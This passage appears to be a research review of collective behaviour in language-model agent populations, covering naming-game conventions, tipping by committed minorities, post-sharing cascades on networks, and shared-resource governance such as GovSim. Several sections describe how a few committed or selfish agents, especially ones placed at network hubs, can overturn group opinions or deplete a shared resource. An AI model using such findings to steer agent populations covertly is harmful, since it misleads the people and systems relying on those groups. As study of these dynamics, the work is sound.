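
Ashery and colleagues measured the same asymmetry in groups of language models, which favoured the letter M over Q. They started each group in full agreement on one letter and then added agents committed to the other.

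| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Sixteen out of 24 is a majority. The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. For most models, the committed agents had only 30 rounds to succeed, so fewer of them might have been enough with more time.

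Damon Centola and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in 2018 and found that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, places the human tipping point between 21 and 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes close to this, but the models' results ranged from 0 to 67%, so at least one was likely to fall near the human range. The human tipping point also varies between groups. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), a 2021 experiment by Andreoni and colleagues showed that measurable features of a group predict its tipping point.

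Larger groups and more words give a similar picture. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the stored probabilities to simulate 10,000 agents. Where anyone could meet anyone, the median share of committed agents needed to replace the favoured word ranged from 17% for GPT-4o to 44% for QwQ-32B. For the less favoured word, it ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.1 to 26% for Phi-4. (These shares also depend on which positions the committed agents occupy in a network.)

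Flint and colleagues' calculation lists agreement on "short" as stable for Llama 3.1, but Passaro's groups abandoned it without any committed agents. This is probably because the calculation assumes that an agent whose whole memory agrees will never deviate, which is only approximately true of a language model.

Bin Tareaf tested smaller open models in groups of 24, with committed minorities of 10 to 40%. Of nine models that formed a convention and went through this test, two gave it up with a 20% minority, two at 30% and three at 40%, while the other two kept it at every size tested. The tipping point therefore also varies widely among models small enough to run on one graphics card.

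### Following a visible majority

In the naming game, agents learn about the group only through their partners. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead showed one agent at a time everyone's current opinion and had it choose between two options, with no reward and no reason to prefer either. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 runs, after about ten choices each. Agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached full agreement.

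For nearly all the models, one number described the behaviour. Let m be the majority's lead as a share of the group, so that a 30 to 20 split gives m = 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses the majority option is

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If β is 2, the 30 to 20 split gives P = 69%. This is more than the 60% who already hold the majority opinion, so the majority grows. If β is 0.5, P is 55% and the majority shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1. Complete agreement takes more, a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, because random choices would otherwise keep producing a few dissenters. This is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

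De Marzo and colleagues found that β fell as groups grew, so each model had a critical size beyond which agreement became practically impossible. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers didn't reach it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with 1,000 agents. Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning generally had larger critical sizes.

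*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the fall in β to models becoming worse at noticing a slight majority as lists get longer, though they still recognise a strong one at any length. De Marzo and colleagues had reported that list length made no major difference to simple counting, which is some evidence against this explanation. Since the critical size rose with capability, the figures above probably don't apply to newer models.

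In the naming game, by contrast, each agent remembers five games regardless of group size, so it never reads a list that gets longer as the group grows. A larger group makes the outcome more certain without making each agent's task harder.

#### Opinions that outlast the pressure behind them

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) adds a bias h to the formula, giving P = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}, and fits it to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. A group can remain on the side its members would not choose from an even start if the bias is small enough for the given β, such as below about 0.27 when β = 2.

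In experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, fifty agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90% started with "biological sex classification", the group kept it in nearly every run. Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion made the group switch, and it did not switch back after these agents were removed. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and the alternative, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

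More than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B fell in the range where a group can become stuck, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the state of a group can depend on influences that are no longer present. The paper calls these states "misaligned", meaning only that the group's opinion differs from the model's own leaning, which may itself be wrong. Although the paper warns about small numbers of manipulative agents, the 35 it added made up 41% of the enlarged group.

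### Groups of different models

Apart from the committed agents, the groups described so far used identical models, but many real systems mix several. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a group of 24 agents, with eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, and its agents started with only that label in memory, repeated 20 times. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The prompt did not mention a reward or a goal of agreement.

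Across 108 trials per model family, the strongest model's label won most often in all seven families. When half the agents ran a larger model and half a smaller one, the larger model's label won 67% of trials for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, close to chance.

Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how consistently each model repeats the most common label in its memory. Agents running a consistent model keep saying their own label while others' labels gradually enter their memory. Agents running a less consistent model say a mixture of labels, so they drift towards the label of the more consistent agents. A committed agent is the extreme case, because nothing it hears affects what it says.

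They measured this consistency in three model families, and in each it increased with model size and predicted which label would win. This is weaker support for the explanation because they estimated the consistency from the same trials. They note that nobody has yet shown how to measure it outside the group. Such a measurement would let a developer predict which model will be most influential before running the system.

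The more capable model's label was no better than the others, so a group's agreement with its strongest member isn't evidence that the member is right. The pattern may also hold when agents invent names. *KoAGE* (2026) mixed four models in small communities, and two of the models proposed 25 of the 31 adopted names. Speaking first doesn't fully explain their success, because the agent that proposed the adopted name spoke first in only eight sessions.

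In mixed groups, language-model agents can adopt people's conventions or people can adopt the agents', depending on the share of agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied this share in a game where players describe things to each other. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, they adapted to the people, and agreement was 8% stronger than among people alone. At intermediate shares, neither side fully adapted and agreement weakened. At high shares, the people adopted the agents' way of speaking.

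### How far the results carry over

The large simulations use two words because, with five remembered games, that gives 1,365 possible memories to measure, while ten words would give about ten billion. This limit also prevents a third word from emerging as a compromise. Agents can agree without a fixed list, though. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents had to name five unfamiliar objects. They first invented many words, then settled on one for each object over 200 rounds. The study's groups had at most 20 members, so it can't show whether the thresholds for large groups also apply to invented words.

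The results also depend on details of the prompt. Bin Tareaf found that describing an agent's persona in a table instead of a sentence stopped one small model, Phi-3, from forming conventions. Telling agents to be self-interested led groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents, which had previously never agreed, to form conventions. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so list order can't explain their results.

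Other critics, Barrie and Törnberg, argue that the agents may be reproducing experiments that appear in their training data. This could explain why groups agree, since models trained on accounts of the naming game might also reach agreement. But it explains collective bias much less convincingly, because no published experiment would lead a model to favour M over Q, or to reverse that preference in groups of six.

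The least realistic assumption may be that membership is fixed. On an open platform such as Moltbook, new agents keep arriving, and they haven't taken part in the earlier games. The one-game example suggests what this would do. If each agent plays about 100 games before a newcomer with no preference replaces it, the equation becomes

dp/dt = 0.1p(1 − p) + 0.01(0.5 − p)

and the share of A settles at about 95% instead of 100%. If agents stay for only 20 games, it settles at about 81%. Faster turnover therefore weakens the agreement and moves the group back towards the newcomers' own first choices. A language model with a longer memory could behave differently, and none of these studies has tested groups whose ordinary members come and go.

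## Posts that spread, or fail to, through networks of language-model agents

In most of the naming-game experiments, any agent could meet any other. On a social network, an agent sees only what the accounts it follows are doing, and some agents follow far more accounts than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether questioning a single agent is still enough to predict what the whole network will do.

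Each simulated network has 1,000 agents that can share a political post. A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, share it at the start. In each round, the software asks every agent with more sharing contacts than before whether it will share the post too. An agent that declines gets another chance when more of its contacts share, and an agent that has shared can't undo it. The cascade ends when a round brings no new sharers.

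The prompt describes the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. It contains the post and the number of followed accounts that support it, and the model has to answer yes or no. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and had no memory of earlier decisions. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

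### How a single agent responds

For a given post, the prompts differ only in the number of contacts and how many of them have shared it, so Baumann and Starnini could measure an agent's behaviour completely. For each of 147 numbers of contacts between 1 and 155, they queried the model 200 times at every possible number of sharers, which took about two million queries per post.

When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the fraction was the same, but the agent shared it 20 to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The agents followed neither of the rules that threshold theories usually assume, in which people act once a fixed number of others have acted, as in Granovetter's riot, or once a fixed fraction have.

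| Contacts | Fraction that must share before the agent is as likely as not to share | The same as a number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

As an agent's number of contacts grows, the required fraction of them falls and the required number rises. People seem to behave differently. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype users whose threshold fractions didn't appear to depend on how many contacts they had. They also cite studies of Twitter, where well-connected users were less likely to share a given message because more messages competed for their attention. The simulated agents had only one post to consider.

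The posts had the most effect on agents with few contacts. The table shows how often an agent shared a post after one of its contacts had shared it.

| Post | 1 of 2 contacts | 1 of 3 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 41% | 20% |
| Migration must be stopped | 4% | 2% |
| The police should be defunded | 69% | 23% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 100% | 82% |

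Replacing "limited" with "stopped" cut the probability by a factor of ten. Baumann and Starnini didn't test other wordings of the gun post, so it isn't clear whether the model was responding to the opinion or to the phrasing.

### How single decisions add up

An agent has a new chance to share a post each time one of its contacts shares it. If the agent has a 10% chance of sharing at each of three exposures, the probability that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%, so it shares with probability 27%. Small probabilities can accumulate for an agent with many contacts. At 2% per exposure, 20 exposures give a 33% chance of sharing.

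The order in which an agent's contacts share makes no difference. Each agent behaves as if it had drawn a hidden threshold at the start and kept it. This is like a person in Granovetter's crowd, except that which thresholds are likely depends on how many contacts the agent has.

Baumann and Starnini used Gleeson and Cahalane's mean-field theory of cascades to get from the behaviour of single agents to that of the network. The theory tracks the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link shares the post. This probability starts at the fraction of agents that are seeds. Each step calculates how likely an agent is to share if each of its other contacts shares with the current probability, then averages over agents with different numbers of contacts to get the new probability. The steps repeat until the probability stops changing.

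Suppose every agent has five contacts and shares a post once at least two of them have shared it. If 6% of agents are seeds, which share the post at the start, the probability that a contact has shared it rises from 6% to 7.9%, 9.1% and 10.2%, and keeps rising until everyone shares. If 5% are seeds, the probability stalls at 9.6%, and only 12% of agents end up sharing. The tipping point is at about 5.1% seeds.

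In this example, a single seed can't start a cascade, because one sharing contact is never enough to make an agent share. According to a condition from the sociologist Duncan Watts, a post can spread from a tiny seed when each new sharer leads, on average, more than one further agent to share. If everyone had three contacts, a new sharer would have two besides the one that prompted it. For the gun post, it would lead an average of 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 others to share, so the post would spread. For "Migration must be limited", it would lead only 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 others to share, so the cascade would soon die out.

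In the study's sparsest network, where agents had an average of two contacts placed at random, the figure was 0.79 for the gun post and 0.03 to 0.33 for the others. It is lower than in the example because agents with one contact can't pass the post on and agents with many rarely respond to a single sharer. At 0.79, each new sharer starts a chain of about five sharers, including itself, before the chain dies out. But when there are several chains, some agents have two or three sharing contacts, which was enough for the gun post to tip. In the theory, about 16 seeds led to roughly 730 sharers.

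### What the theory predicted correctly

Baumann and Starnini compared the theory with full simulations, in which the language model made every decision, on three kinds of network. Two had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, each new agent linked to three existing ones, which produced an average of about six contacts and a few hubs with up to 155. The table gives the theory's tipping points, the number of seeds per 1,000 agents at which a post reaches half the network.

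| Post | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 214 | 102 | 61 |
| Migration must be stopped | more than 300 | 211 | 133 |
| The police should be defunded | 187 | 135 | 99 |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 16 | 58 | 44 |

In the full simulations, the tipping points ranged from 59 to 206 on the random network with five contacts, compared with a predicted range of 58 to 211. On the network with hubs, they ranged from 56 to 147, compared with a predicted 44 to 133. The theory also correctly predicted which cascades would jump in size as the number of seeds increased and which would grow smoothly. On the sparsest network, only the gun post's cascade jumped.

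Some of this agreement was inevitable, because the simulated agents received the same prompts as the agent in the measurement and had no other information. It is therefore more puzzling that the police post, and to a lesser extent "Migration must be limited", spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini report this exception without explaining it.

### What goes wrong without the number of contacts

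Earlier studies measured one response and gave it to every agent. To see what errors this introduces on a network, Baumann and Starnini tried two shortcuts. The first averages the measured responses over all the numbers of contacts that occur in the network, so that only the fraction of sharers matters. The second gives every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts, as if they had measured it in one large group. This second response can be applied according to either the fraction or the number of contacts who share.

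The next table shows how much each shortcut's predicted cascade size differed from the size predicted with the full measurement, in percentage points of the whole network. The figures are averages over the four posts and over seed shares from 0.5% to 30%.

| Response given to every agent | Random, 5 contacts | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all numbers of contacts | 7 | 25 |
| Agent with 155 contacts, by fraction | 36 | 26 |
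| Agent with 155 contacts, by number | 48 | 59 |

An agent with 155 contacts may share when 10% of them have. If that threshold is treated as a fraction, an agent with four contacts needs only one sharer, so the shortcut predicts that every post takes over every network from five seeds. If it is treated as a number, the same agent needs 12 or more sharers, which is more than it has contacts, so the shortcut predicts that nothing spreads.

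The average predicts poorly on the network with hubs because it gives every number of contacts equal weight, however few agents have that number. In that network, 71% of agents have three to five contacts. Only 11% have ten or more, but contact counts that high make up 94% of the average. For "Migration must be limited", the averaged agent has a 50% chance of sharing once 20% of its contacts have shared, while most agents in the network need 37 to 46%. The predicted tipping points are therefore at most 10 seeds per 1,000 instead of 44 to 133.

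Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts, or by how often a cascade reaches them, reduces the mean error over all posts and networks from 14 points to 9 or 8 respectively. But the error rises in three of the twelve cases. No fixed correction would work, because the direction of the error depends on the post. On the sparsest network, the unweighted average gives an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 45% chance of sharing the gun post instead of 82%, and so fails to predict a cascade that happened.

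The error from averaging depends on how unequal the agents are in their number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini started with a network in which every agent had seven contacts, where averaging causes no error, and rewired it without changing the total number of links. By the end, the error was 17 to 30 points.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* argues that what each agent perceives decides whether an average agent can replace a population. If all agents see the same trending feed, the error from this replacement shrinks with the square root of the population, so a hundred times as many agents give a tenth of the error. If they see only their own contacts, some error remains however large the population is. Platforms usually choose the feed, so their recommendation systems also affect how predictable their agents are.

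### Networks can change the outcome as well as the forecast

Passaro and colleagues also put their naming-game agents on networks, using responses measured without a network. Baumann and Starnini point out that this assumes an agent's response doesn't depend on its position in the network. The assumption is safer in the naming game than for shared posts, because the naming-game prompt doesn't mention how many contacts an agent has.

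Agents with only four contacts each took up to twelve times as long to agree as agents who could all meet one another. For two word pairs, the network also changed which word GPT-4o groups settled on. "Tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5% of runs with free mixing, while "short" won at least 94.5% of runs on the four-contact network. Llama 3.1 groups never agreed on "young" or "old" in large, freely mixing populations, but always agreed when each agent had four fixed contacts. They stopped agreeing when the researchers gave the agents new partners before every game, so the agreement depended on neighbours influencing each other repeatedly. A mean-field theory that treats contacts as independent would not predict this agreement.

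Committed agents can overturn a convention with the smallest numbers when they occupy a network's hubs. On the most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they sat at random positions and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. For most models, randomly placed committed agents also tipped networks more easily than freely mixing groups. A test in which every agent can meet every other may therefore overstate how robust a population is. Baumann and Starnini's theory also allows the first sharers of a post to be in chosen positions, so it could predict how much further the post would spread if the hubs shared it first.

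Real networks are also clustered: an agent's contacts often follow each other. The theory assumes that they don't, so it is less accurate on clustered networks. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) simulated 30 agents that could adopt a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. Near the tipping point, the claim reached 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones with the same average number of contacts. Clustering helps a claim spread when agents need several endorsements, because neighbours who share contacts can reinforce one another. The software converted each agent's share of believing neighbours into a number out of ten, which hides how many contacts the agent has. This probably had little effect here because the agents had similar numbers of contacts, but it would be risky on a network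 with hubs.

### How far the result reaches

The measurement covers one language model, Mistral 7B, with one prompt and four posts. Mistral 7B is much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, and there is no evidence yet that the stronger models' responses vary with the number of contacts in the same way. The prompt also treats sharing as support, although people often share posts to criticise them. If the model declined to take a position five times in a row, a coin flip determined its position, so a post that the model often refused to judge would seem more popular than it was.

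The assumption of a fixed network is a milder limitation, because the measured response works for any network as long as it covers the number of contacts each account has. Accounts can therefore join or leave between cascades without new queries. But the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, so covering hubs with up to 1,000 contacts would take about 100 million queries per post. If agents choose their own contacts, the network also has to be predicted. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), fifty agents with memory and no assigned goal began by mixing widely and narrowed their contacts to a few lasting pairs in all ten runs.

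#### Agents that remember

Combining three 10% chances into 27% assumes that each decision is independent. An agent that remembers declining might repeat its answer, and its probability of sharing would stay at 10%. If the agent remembers only its own refusals, this is easy to account for. When a third contact shares the post, an agent that hasn't shared it yet must have declined twice, so one could add those two refusals to the prompt and measure again with the same number of queries.

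Memories of conversations, or of who shared what, are much harder to account for because the number of possible histories soon becomes too large to measure, as it does in the naming game with ten words. Memory can also change the kind of outcome. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Without memory, the agents formed stable cooperative clusters. As memory grew longer, the clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed, and eventually most agents cheated. The agents' written reasoning suggests that the model interpreted longer histories more negatively.

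#### Agents that differ

A count of sharers leaves out both the agents' personas and who the sharers are. If agents have different personas, each persona needs its own response. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that agents they described as credulous adopted a claim after one peer endorsed it, while those they described as hardened never did. They also found that a plausible claim needed three endorsements from experts but more than nine from unreliable peers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites experiments in which agents were more likely to adopt wrong answers from peers with a similar identity.

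Mixing models adds another difficulty. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), seven open models classified texts, then reconsidered after reading the answer and explanation of a model that disagreed. How far a model shifted depended on which models were paired, but more on the listener than on the speaker. Giving each listening model one response, whatever the speaker, as Baumann and Starnini propose, is therefore a reasonable first approximation. Testing a model alone is not enough to show how easily it can be persuaded. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same answer every time for 99.95% of the texts in a sarcasm test, yet it was among the easiest to persuade.

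There are soon too many combinations of persona, model and neighbours to measure them all, so some researchers fit a formula to a sample. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents with different personas, that exchanged written messages over eight rounds. In their formula, the probability that an agent holds an opinion depends on its persona's leaning and on its neighbours' opinions, with different weights for friendly and unfriendly neighbours.

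The formula's score gives changed and unchanged opinions equal weight. For GPT-4o mini agents discussing political statements on new networks, the formula scored 77% when it predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions. A version that used only the group's average opinion scored 57%, and a baseline that assumed no agent changes its mind scored 64%. The formula also scored 70% for a group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the approach isn't limited to small or identical models.

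However, the formula predicts the mix of outcomes better than it predicts any single group's outcome. When El and colleagues ran a group four times with the same personas, question and network, the runs often ended differently. No measurement of the agents could remove that uncertainty, because it comes from the randomness in the models' answers.

Better predictions of individual agents don't guarantee better predictions of the group. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed 9,455 groups of language-model agents. Adding the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of single agents in all 16 settings, but how much it improved group forecasts depended on the setting. When forecasting, the network formula works from its own earlier predictions, so an error in the first round can affect every later one. Adding past opinions gave mixed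 results in Itkin's new experiments. For a Qwen model, it helped once the first three rounds were known, but a simple two-state model fitted to those rounds did better than the network formula.

#### Agents that pursue goals

Baumann and Starnini's agents had the goal of maximising engagement but never learned whether a post had brought them any. If they did, their next decision would depend on past rewards, and measuring it would require varying those rewards as well as the number of sharers. The agents also had to respond each time the software prompted them. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that have lasting memory and shared tools and can act unprompted or ignore a request. For such agents, one would first have to measure how often they notice a post and respond to it.

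Baumann and Starnini suggest adding one feature at a time and comparing the predicted cascade with a full simulation at each step. The remaining gap would show how much the measurement still leaves out. The same method could test platform changes in advance, such as showing agents the fraction of their contacts who shared a post instead of the number, or showing neither.

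## AI agents that share limited resources or work in teams

When one agent takes a fish, an hour of computing time or a free appointment, the others can't have it, whereas sharing a post uses nothing up. Internet senders also compete for limited capacity, but a link is free again as soon as they slow down. If users take too much from a stock that has to grow back, such as fish, they can lose it for good.

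### A lake with five users

Suppose a lake can support 100 tonnes of fish. Five users fish it each season, and the remaining stock doubles before the next season, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. If each user takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so they can keep fishing at this rate indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake is empty after three seasons.

| Season | Stock at the start | Catch | Left to grow |
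|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In those three seasons the users catch 160 tonnes instead of 150, and after that they catch nothing.

A user can still gain by taking more than their share. Suppose one user takes 20 tonnes one season while the other four take 10 each. The stock falls to 80 tonnes, and to restore it, all five have to limit themselves to 6 tonnes each the next season. The greedy user gains 10 tonnes and then loses 4, each of the others loses 4, and the group as a whole loses 10. Economists call a stock like this a common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep people out and each person's use leaves less for the rest.

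A fixed catch can wipe out a shared stock even if nobody is greedy. Suppose five users share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each season's catch double, up to that limit. If each user takes 10 tonnes, a full lake stays full. But if disease kills 20 tonnes and everyone keeps taking 10, the stock goes from 80 to 60 to 20 and then to nothing, because the shortfall doubles every season. If each user instead takes 9% of the current stock, the remaining 55% doubles to 110% of the previous stock, and the lake is full again after three seasons. In normal years, each user then catches 9 tonnes instead of 10.

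### Ostrom's principles as software

Dividing a shared resource into private property or putting a single authority in charge could prevent overuse. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that instead managed shared resources under their own rules. Some of these arrangements failed, and Ostrom identified eight principles behind the ones that lasted. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of them into formal rules for software agents.

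| Ostrom's principle | Rule for software agents | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Agents apply to join, and a gatekeeper admits them by fixed criteria or at its own discretion | Newcomers get no share until they are members |
| Rules that fit local conditions | A head serves requests in order when the pool is full, and rations when it is low | Prevents a scramble when supplies are short |
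| Users help to change the rules | Members vote on how to share the pool | Settles disagreements about the rules |
| Monitoring by users | One member checks the stock and reports anyone who takes too much | Detects cheating |
| Graduated sanctions | The head suspends an offender for 5, 10 and then 15 steps, and after that the offender loses its membership | Deters cheating but lets offenders reform |
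| Cheap ways to resolve conflicts | A suspended member can appeal to the head | Corrects unfair punishment |

The other two principles are that outside authorities respect the group's right to govern itself, and that large systems consist of smaller self-governing ones. The software has no outside authority, and Pitt and colleagues left nested groups for later work. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* also includes the requirement that what users receive should match the labour, materials or money they contribute. The simulation omits this because its pool refills by itself.

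Suppose the pool holds 3,000 units and 100 members each ask for 50. Under rationing, each gets 30. If one member takes 50 anyway and the monitor notices, the head suspends that member for five steps. The member can appeal, and the head cancels the suspension if the monitor hasn't reported that member in the previous 30 steps.

The rules also distinguish between what an agent is physically able to do, what it has the power to do and what it is permitted to do. An outsider can physically take from the pool, but its requests have no effect. An official has the power to expel any member, but is permitted to do so only once the member's offences reach a set limit, so the other members can tell when an official oversteps.

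#### What the rules achieved

Pitt and colleagues simulated 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a pool of up to 10,000 units for 500 steps, with a refill rate that varied over time. Half of the outsiders stole from the pool.

The pool ran dry after about 140 steps when the rules only guarded its boundary, even though all the members obeyed them. Rules that also allocated shares helped in a fifth of the runs. When the members also voted on the allocation method, all 100 runs reached the end. This is weaker evidence for voting than it seems, because in the runs without a vote an outside authority chose the method by the same reasoning but only once every 50 steps. An authority that chose more often might have done just as well.

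In a harder test, half of the members also cheated, and some took the wrong amount by accident.

| Rules in force | Resources that agents obtained, as a share of the theoretical maximum |
|---|---|
| Boundaries, allocation and voting | 38% |
| The same, plus monitoring and expulsion after one offence | 50% |
| The same, plus graduated sanctions | 77% |
| The same, plus appeals | 79% |

Monitoring with instant expulsion saved most of the pools, but more than half of the members were expelled, many of them for accidents. Graduated sanctions kept more members in the group and gave cheaters a reason to change.

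Enforcement can also use up more resources than it saves. Checking 10% of the members at every step used up 500 units, or 5% of a full pool. When half the members cheated, these checks raised the resources that agents obtained from 30% to 65% of the maximum. When no member cheated, the checks emptied the pool before step 150 in every run and reduced the resources obtained from 99% to 20% of the maximum.

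Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. "Necessary" is too strong, because honest members did best with only the first three rules. The simulation also leaves out some of the hardest problems. The monitor never makes mistakes, someone always fills the role of head, and nobody joins after the start, so the rule for admitting newcomers was largely untested.

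### Language models at the lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five language-model agents in GovSim share the lake described above for 12 months. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and then talk. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

Most of the 15 models destroyed the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Discussion helped, since the four strongest models overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk. The agents mostly used discussion to negotiate limits. They had no means of enforcing these limits, and only 1% of their remarks fell into the category that included punishment.

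Piatti and colleagues also added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The group then lasted the year in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 without the newcomer, and the average agent caught about half as much. The difference of three runs is small and could be due to chance, but the fall in the catch is less likely to be.

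Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the shared stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, made groups last four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues interpret this as moral reasoning of the form "what if everybody did that?". But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models couldn't work out for themselves.

#### What later models changed

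Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing scenario with newer models in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. DeepSeek-V3 sustained the lake in all three runs and caught 99.5% of the possible maximum. GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month because each of the five agents took 20 tonnes. With the extra sentence, it managed the lake perfectly.

Mixed groups show how many careless members a careful group can absorb.

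| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 of 3 |

The GPT-4o-mini agents reduced their catch after the DeepSeek agents explained the danger, but the first discussion came after the first catch. With one careless agent, 40 tonnes remained, enough for the stock to recover. Three careless agents would leave only 20. A rule that newcomers must accept before their first catch, like the gatekeeper's, would avoid this.

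The way a task is described also affects the outcome. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents have to remove it. The mathematics is the same, but 8 of 11 models succeeded in every run, compared with 3 of the same 11 at the lake. The agents in the house often discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out a limitation of GovSim, which is that its agents can only talk and all have equal rights to the resource. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents can propose rules and vote on them, and the software enforces them. The rules can fine members, transfer fish between them or expel someone. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised by 22.5 percentage points the share of runs in which all five members survived.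 The advantage disappeared when the lake couldn't feed all five, since no sharing rule could save everyone.

### Hundreds of assistants that can't talk

Assistants that work for hundreds of different people often can't discuss a plan together, as a group of five could. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models, all small for their generation, to write strategies for such cases: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote a strategy in words, under an instruction to be either collective or selfish, and then turned it into code. The strategies played 20-round games in groups of 4 to 256, and each player learned only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

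- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all players.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes one.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a regrowing stock either with restraint or intensively.

Larger groups make selfishness more tempting. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. In both groups, each player ends up with two units if everyone contributes and one if nobody does.

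Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant. After a few games in random groups, each user compared results with one other user and could copy that user's choice. With results on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of copying was 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the other user's lead, so it was 50% for equal results and at most 73%. After 2,000 generations, small and large groups had very different outcomes.

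| Game | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

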